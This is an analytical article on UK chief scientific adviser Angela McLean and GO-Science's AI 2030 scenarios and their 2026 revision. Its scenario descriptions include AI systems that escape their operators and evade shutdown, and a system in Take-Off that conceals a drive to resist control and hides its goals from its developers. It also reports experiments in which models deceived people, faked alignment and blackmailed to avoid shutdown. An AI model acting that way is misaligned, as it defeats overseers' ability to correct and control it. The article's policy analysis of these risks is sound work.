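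McLean compared regulating AI with regulating medicines, though she acknowledged that people had argued "vigorously" to her against the comparison. A new drug is tested in glassware, then usually in animals, then in a few people. AI had no equivalent of even those early stages, and AISI would have to invent them. Drug regulation also requires the company to show that its product is safe. Applying that rule to AI would settle where the burden of proof lies, which the annex left open, but McLean did not recommend going that far.

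In October 2024 a peer asked Angela McLean whether anyone in government could say "stop" if a use of AI was going wrong. In the transcript, *Government Chief Scientific Adviser*, she replied that AI safety rules were not in place and would need new regulation, and that discussions were under way. She referred the peer's question to the science department. Two years later, the Commons business committee still listed the lack of any power to stop a dangerous system among the gaps in the law.

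Open models worried McLean because there might be nobody to regulate. She thought the most challenging of the office's scenarios was probably one in which open models beat closed ones. Ministers would then face "an anthill" of providers instead of four or five companies "that we can squash when they are bad". Most of the experts her staff consulted had not expected open models to catch up with the leading companies. But her point holds even if they stay behind, because a model can be good enough for fraud without being the best.

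Lord Foster asked whether McLean shared Vallance's view that developers should be free to mine copyrighted work. She did not answer directly, but read from her published advice that a voluntary code "should not run counter to IP value creation". When he suggested that she had no view, she said she thought the passage expressed one. Her position was closer to the creative industries' than Vallance's was, though she did not reject the copyright exception he favoured. She also told the Communications and Digital Committee that companies using public data to build products for sale should pay for it.

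McLean's firmest views were about expertise. She agreed that regulators might need more money and skills, and wanted them to have freedom over pay and to exchange staff with the companies they regulate. The committee's chair pointed out that this could make regulators too close to industry. McLean accepted that risk but thought it was worth managing because regulators so needed experienced people.

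McLean wanted the civil service to recruit people who had spent ten years or more in research and train them as generalists. Somebody had recently shown her an experiment in a subject she didn't know, and she could still see that the results were meaningless because no treatment had been repeated. By October 2024 the civil service's graduate scheme for scientists and engineers had about 140 members, up from 47 in 2017, and her office was working on a mid-career route.

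Government departments run different and ageing IT systems, so an AI tool that works in one often cannot be used in another. McLean told the October 2024 hearing that there was plenty of ordinary automation to do first: "if we cannot walk, let us learn how to walk". She feared officials would automate an existing process without asking whether they needed it.

She also seemed to change her emphasis on transparency. In 2023 she said that doctors use medicines that work for reasons nobody knows, and that transparency may reduce performance. In 2024 she called transparency in decision-making "essential" and said people must be able to contest decisions. Peers had raised the Horizon scandal, in which the Post Office prosecuted branch managers using evidence from faulty software. The two positions are compatible, because a trial can show that a drug is safe enough for patients in general, but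 a branch manager accused of theft needs to challenge one particular result.

### The council's advice on AI sovereignty

McLean wrote the foreword to the June 2026 revision of the office's AI scenarios. The Council for Science and Technology, which she co-chairs, has turned to Britain's dependence on foreign technology. Its first advice on this, *Building a sovereign AI chip design industry in the UK* (2025), made six recommendations on training chip designers, financing their companies and giving them access to infrastructure.

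In July 2026 the council wrote to Narayan, the AI minister, about AI as a whole. The government published the letter on 19 October, and Koopman (2026), in *AI minister warned UK risks becoming 'high-value AI customer'*, reported its contents. The council wanted a national plan identifying where Britain needs its own capability, where it can accept dependence and where it could lead. It said ministers should map the country's AI infrastructure and have one official coordinate investment decisions. They should also try out British models in public services, including health and national security, while keeping access to the best foreign ones.

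The council suggested reserving national supercomputing capacity for these trials and considering an open-source British model that the Alan Turing Institute had proposed. Vallance had doubted in 2023 that a public project could rival the big companies' language models. The council's plan does not depend on matching them, since a weaker model may be good enough for many public services. It is harder to say whether a weaker model is good enough for national security, and a trial would help settle that.

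The letter gives the view of the whole council. The Council for Science and Technology's *meeting summary, June 2025* (2025) lists 18 members present, including McLean and John Browne as the two chairs. As a chair, she probably helped to shape the advice, but the letter is weaker evidence of her views than her own answers to Parliament. It also concerns a different problem from most of those answers. Her office's annex had treated the concentration of AI in a few companies partly as a safety risk, while the council was mainly concerned with whether Britain would have any say over the technology and share in its profits.

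## The AI scenarios for 2030 and their 2026 revision

Angela McLean's staff at GO-Science outlined five scenarios for 2030 in their 2023 paper on frontier AI risks, then developed them into a full report, *AI 2030 Scenarios* (2024). The cover is dated January 2024, but the UK government published the report on 28 April 2025, as an annex to its discussion paper for the Bletchley summit.

A scenario is a coherent account of one plausible future, not a forecast. Officials use a set of scenarios to stress-test a proposed policy, which means checking how it would perform if AI developed in different ways.

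### How 32 possible futures became five

More than 70 experts from industry, universities and government contributed. GO-Science used workshops and reading to identify 27 uncertainties, such as whether AI systems would be able to improve themselves and whether computing power would run short. It grouped these into five "critical uncertainties", factors that were important and hard to foresee: how capable AI would become, who would own it and have access to it, how safe it would be, how much people would use it, and how far countries would cooperate.

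Staff described two extremes for 2030 for each of the five factors, which gave 32 possible combinations. Capability, for example, ran from systems that only respond when called on to an early AGI that sets its own goals. Staff then compared each extreme with those of the other four factors and removed combinations that made little sense, which left 13. Experts voted for the five they found most diverse and interesting.

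Each pair of extremes appears in eight of the 32 combinations, so ruling out only four pairs can leave 13. A few judgements about which extremes could occur together may therefore have determined which futures officials would consider. The vote then selected five of the 13 for variety, and nothing in the method makes those five more likely than the other eight.

Staff left new UK policy out of the scenarios so that teams could test a proposal, such as a licensing law, against a future without it. They also left out any mainly favourable future, because most of the experts thought a good outcome would require government action. The report describes AI's possible benefits separately. These choices make the scenarios useful for testing policy but a poor guide to how AI will probably turn out, since GO-Science itself thought it implausible that the government would do nothing before 2030.

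Each scenario has scores from 1 (low) to 5 (high). A high score for access means powerful models are widely available, and a high score for safety means they are safer.

| Scenario | What happens by 2030 | Capability | Access | Safety | Use | Cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unpredictable Advanced AI | Open-source developers release powerful agents; accidents and attacks follow, along with scientific breakthroughs | 5 | 5 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
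| AI Disrupts the Workforce | Big companies' specialised systems automate many jobs, and the public turns against them | 4 | 1 | 5 | 3 | 1 |
| AI "Wild West" | Many suppliers, some in authoritarian states, sell moderately capable AI; fraud and other misuse overwhelm the authorities | 3 | 5 | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| Advanced AI on a Knife's Edge | A company launches an apparent AGI that nobody can fully evaluate | 5 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 2 |
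| AI Disappoints | Progress is slow, investors leave and most people are indifferent | 1 | 1 | 4 | 2 | 3 |

The office also imagined turning points in 2025 that might lead to each future, but it did not publish them until nearly a third of that year had passed. The "AI Disappoints" scenario begins with a crash in AI investment, but outside funding for AI companies grew by over 200% in 2025, according to the revised report, GO-Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026). The "Wild West" scenario, in which authoritarian states start to sell cheap, capable AI abroad, was closer to events, as the Chinese company DeepSeek had released a low-cost model in January 2025.

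In the "Unpredictable Advanced AI" scenario, agents that cause unintended damage arrive in the late 2020s, after an open-source breakthrough. The incidents that OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI reported in the summer of 2026 happened earlier and did not depend on such a breakthrough.

### What members of the public thought

Thinks, a research company, tried out the scenarios on 32 people in three locations. Each person attended a workshop in person and then another online. They considered how much safety, capability, use and constraints on AI mattered, both before and after discussing the five futures.

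They agreed that safety mattered most. They saw job losses as inevitable and held government and regulators responsible for both protecting jobs and making AI safe. Their favourite scenario was AI Disappoints because, as one of them put it, "society is still here, and jobs are still here". Some were willing to accept wasted investment for that outcome.

A group of 32 can show what people worry about and why, but not how many people in the country agree. GO-Science acknowledged that the exercise was smaller and quicker than it should have been. The scenarios also emphasised problems, which probably made risks easier to picture than benefits. But participants had expressed more concern than excitement before they saw any scenarios, so the design does not explain all of their caution.

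### What changed in 2026

The revision came out on 15 June 2026. GO-Science produced it with AISI and the science department, and people from 12 departments joined the workshops. The 16 outside experts who reviewed or advised on it included Shane Legg of Google DeepMind and the economist Diane Coyle. In her foreword, McLean said she wanted the scenarios to become "a shared baseline for cross-government thinking". She called them tools rather than predictions, though she thought it clear that AI would have a profound impact by 2030.

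GO-Science now uses six critical uncertainties because it separated the displacement of workers from the adoption of AI. A scenario can therefore describe a country that uses AI heavily and keeps most people in work. For instance, Augmented Growth and Take-Off both score 4 for adoption, but Augmented Growth scores 2 for displacement and Take-Off scores 5.

The 2026 revision replaced "safety" with "security", as AISI's name had the year before. Security now covers malicious use, which the office had previously counted under levels of use, as well as alignment (whether AI acts as its operators intend), human control and the ability to understand a model's reasoning. The earlier report had singled out bias as a priority for action, but the revision omits it from both its list of uncertainties and its key findings. A single security score also hides differences that matter for policy. In Take-Off,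 which scores 1, the leading systems resist users' attempts to bypass their safeguards but secretly pursue goals of their own.

| Scenario | Closest earlier scenario | Capability | Distribution and access | Security | Adoption | Labour displacement | Cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow Burn | AI Disappoints | 1 | 3 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Open Frontier | AI "Wild West" | 1 | 5 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
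| Augmented Growth | None | 3 | 3 | 5 | 4 | 2 | 5 |
| Transformation Economy | AI Disrupts the Workforce | 3 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| Take-Off | Advanced AI on a Knife's Edge, with parts of Unpredictable Advanced AI | 5 | 2 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 1 |

These scores come from the scenario narratives. Annex C, which compares the old and new sets, gives Slow Burn an access score of 2 instead of 3. Each scale runs between two plausible extremes. *UK government sets out five AI scenarios to stress-test policy* (2026), an article from Global Government Forum, a news site for officials, wrongly described the scales as running from the least to the most unpredictable outcome.

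The scores in the two reports are not directly comparable, because the scales moved as AI improved. Even the lowest capability score in the 2026 report represents AI well beyond that year's models. Open Frontier scores 1 for capability and its predecessor scored 3, yet AI in Open Frontier writes nearly all code and can run cyberattacks lasting weeks.

Annex A groups the scenarios by three paths for AI capability. On the slowest, AI outperforms people at a minority of cognitive tasks and progress slows after 2028. In Slow Burn, public opposition and legal worries limit its use, and job losses fall mainly on junior staff. In Open Frontier, open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify, nearly match the best closed ones. Both businesses and criminals benefit, and some AI systems escape their operators and evade shutdown.

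On the middle path, AI matches an average person at most cognitive tasks and can do most of what a remote worker does. Augmented Growth and Transformation Economy have the same capability score, so their differences come from how people use AI and who owns it. In Augmented Growth, people still supervise most work, unemployment stays stable and wages rise. In Transformation Economy, two American companies dominate, only half of the workers who lose their jobs find new ones, and weaker consumer spending cancels out nearly all the expected growth.

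Take-Off is the only scenario on the fastest path. AI automates its own research and outperforms experts at almost everything from 2029. The US government and its leading companies control the best systems, China is close behind, and both sides neglect safety. During training, the leading system acquired a drive to resist control, which it conceals, while people approve recommendations they barely understand.

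GO-Science added a new scenario, Augmented Growth, to give a more balanced picture. It is hard to reconcile with the rule against including UK policy. In it, the EU and the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance that includes Britain, have agreed international safety standards, and Britain could hardly have joined them without making policy.

The evidence in Annex B shows that the forecasts depend heavily on what rate of progress counts as "continuing". METR, an organisation that tests AI models, estimates the length of the software tasks that models can complete in about half of attempts. GO-Science gives 4 minutes for March 2024 and 12 hours for February 2026, a doubling roughly every three months. Yet the annex puts the doubling time at about seven months, citing research from 2025. Starting from 12 hours, models would reach tasks that take a person a working month in early 2027 at the faster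 rate, or in mid-2028 at the slower one. The middle path, in which models do such tasks by 2030, therefore looks cautious, at least for software. The office warns, however, that software tasks are tidier than most work and that half the attempts fail.

### The wording on existential harm

In 2023 GO-Science found "insufficient evidence to rule out" an existential threat from AI, but it also reported that many experts were doubtful. The first scenarios report repeated those doubts. In 2026 GO-Science included among its key findings that AI could cause "serious, potentially even existential harms, without government intervention", and it no longer mentioned the experts' doubts alongside that finding.

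This statement is firmer, although "could" and "potentially" leave the probability as open as before. Annex B gives it some support. It reports that models in experiments had deceived people, pretended to share their users' aims and used blackmail to avoid being shut down, and that there was no known way to make alignment reliable. The reference to government intervention has less support, because the scenarios leave out UK policy and so cannot show how much harm such policy would prevent.

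### An illustration: reporting large training runs

Suppose Parliament required companies selling AI in Britain to tell AISI before using more than a set amount of computing power to train a model, and to report their safety tests afterwards. GO-Science suggests asking what would help or hinder a policy in each scenario, whether it would count as a success in 2030, who would gain or lose, and what officials should do differently now. The answers here are illustrative, not GO-Science's own.

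In **Open Frontier**, the law mostly fails. There are many developers, and Western rules have little influence over the leading Chinese ones. Much of the danger comes after training, when someone downloads a model and removes its safeguards, which takes too little computing power to trigger a report. Companies that obey the law take on a burden that their rivals avoid. Officials would need to extend the reporting duty to businesses that host or distribute modified models.

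**Augmented Growth** suits the policy best because a few American companies build the leading systems and allied governments already share standards. It would still be hard to confirm that countries comply, but inspectors could compare the reports with records of chips and electricity use. The policy fits well partly because the scenario assumes the kind of cooperation that a reporting law would need.

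In **Take-Off**, there are few large training runs to track, but the US government controls them and treats them as a matter of national security. It might refuse to report them to the UK government. Even an honest report could mislead, because the leading system hides its aims from its own developers. AISI would need to run its own tests, and the UK would need to reach an agreement with the United States before 2029, while it still had something to bargain with.

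An early agreement with Washington would help in both Augmented Growth and Take-Off, so it is a sensible first step, though it would do little about modified Chinese models. In all three scenarios, a duty to report would not give ministers the power to stop a training run.

### How far to trust the scenarios

GO-Science admitted that experts had developed and reviewed the first set of scenarios quickly, to be ready for the 2023 summit, and that the set might have missed some evidence or points of view. The second set had its own workshops and reviewers, but four of its five scenarios are based on the first set, so it retains some of the choices made in a hurry.

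Neither report gives probabilities. GO-Science argues that nobody can calculate the odds when even the range of outcomes is unknown. That is reasonable, but a department with a limited budget still has to decide which future to prepare for first. According to the key findings, a few companies will probably continue to dominate frontier AI, which makes Open Frontier, where many companies and countries compete, look less likely than the other scenarios.

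Recent results in mathematics raise doubts about the two slow scenarios, in which AI in 2030 remains "limited at producing novel insights". On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers, as Understanding AI reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026). He had found it with the company's model, Claude. Four days later, OpenAI released AI solutions to two major open problems in optimisation, which the researcher Sophie Huiberts described in *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!* (2026).

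GO-Science had made an exception for some of this. Even on the slow path, AI outperforms experts in "verifiable domains", where a computer can check answers, such as coding and certain parts of mathematics. Models learn faster in these fields because they get reliable feedback on a huge scale. Alpöge released the proof in Lean, a programming language for machine-checked mathematics, and the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

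But the exception does not cover everything. For the slow path, Annex A lists software engineering, cybersecurity and optimisation as examples of such fields. Mathematics appears only on the middle path, where AI far outperforms experts in it. A few proofs do not establish such a lead, but they came within six months of publication and three years before 2030. Finding a proof is also different from checking one, and a problem that had defeated mathematicians for 167 years presumably required new ideas. Some of those ideas may have been Alpöge's. In Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), Alpöge describes guiding the approach until Claude pulled far ahead near the end.

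The slow scenarios could still be right about work that has no clearly correct answer, such as negotiating or deciding which experiment to run. Annex B warns that progress in mathematics and coding may not carry over to such tasks, and the proofs are weak evidence about whether it will. Slow Burn's account of the economy also remains plausible, because limited adoption explains much of the outcome it describes. But its view that AI in 2030 will be poor at producing new insights needs revising, and Annex B had already noted early signs of progress in that area.

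The 2026 scenarios are weakest on adoption. GO-Science generally assumes that more capable AI leads to more use, though it acknowledges that law, culture or restricted access could prevent this. Its own evidence shows that the gap between capability and use can be wide. Only about one in four UK firms used AI in 2026, and fewer than a third of employees in those firms did. Yet no scenario now combines high capability with low adoption. The first set had one, Unpredictable Advanced AI, which scored 5 for capability and 2 for use, but GO-Science merged it into Take-Off.

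McLean wrote that officials across government had used the first set of scenarios to stress-test policies. The report says the set is in regular demand, but it names no policy that changed as a result. The Department of Health and Social Care, the only department whose use of the scenarios GO-Science describes in detail, adapted the framework to look for weaknesses in its strategies. It assumed that AI would be highly capable, chose the scenarios Augmented Growth, Transformation Economy and Take-Off, and refined them through interviews with clinicians, regulators and others.

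After November's proofs, it seems reasonable to assume that AI will be capable. But all three of the department's scenarios also assume high adoption, with scores of 4 or 5. The health service could have excellent AI that hospitals cannot use, because their computer systems are too old or nobody has settled who is liable for mistakes. A plan that relied on AI to save staff time would then fail, and testing it against the three scenarios would not have revealed the problem.
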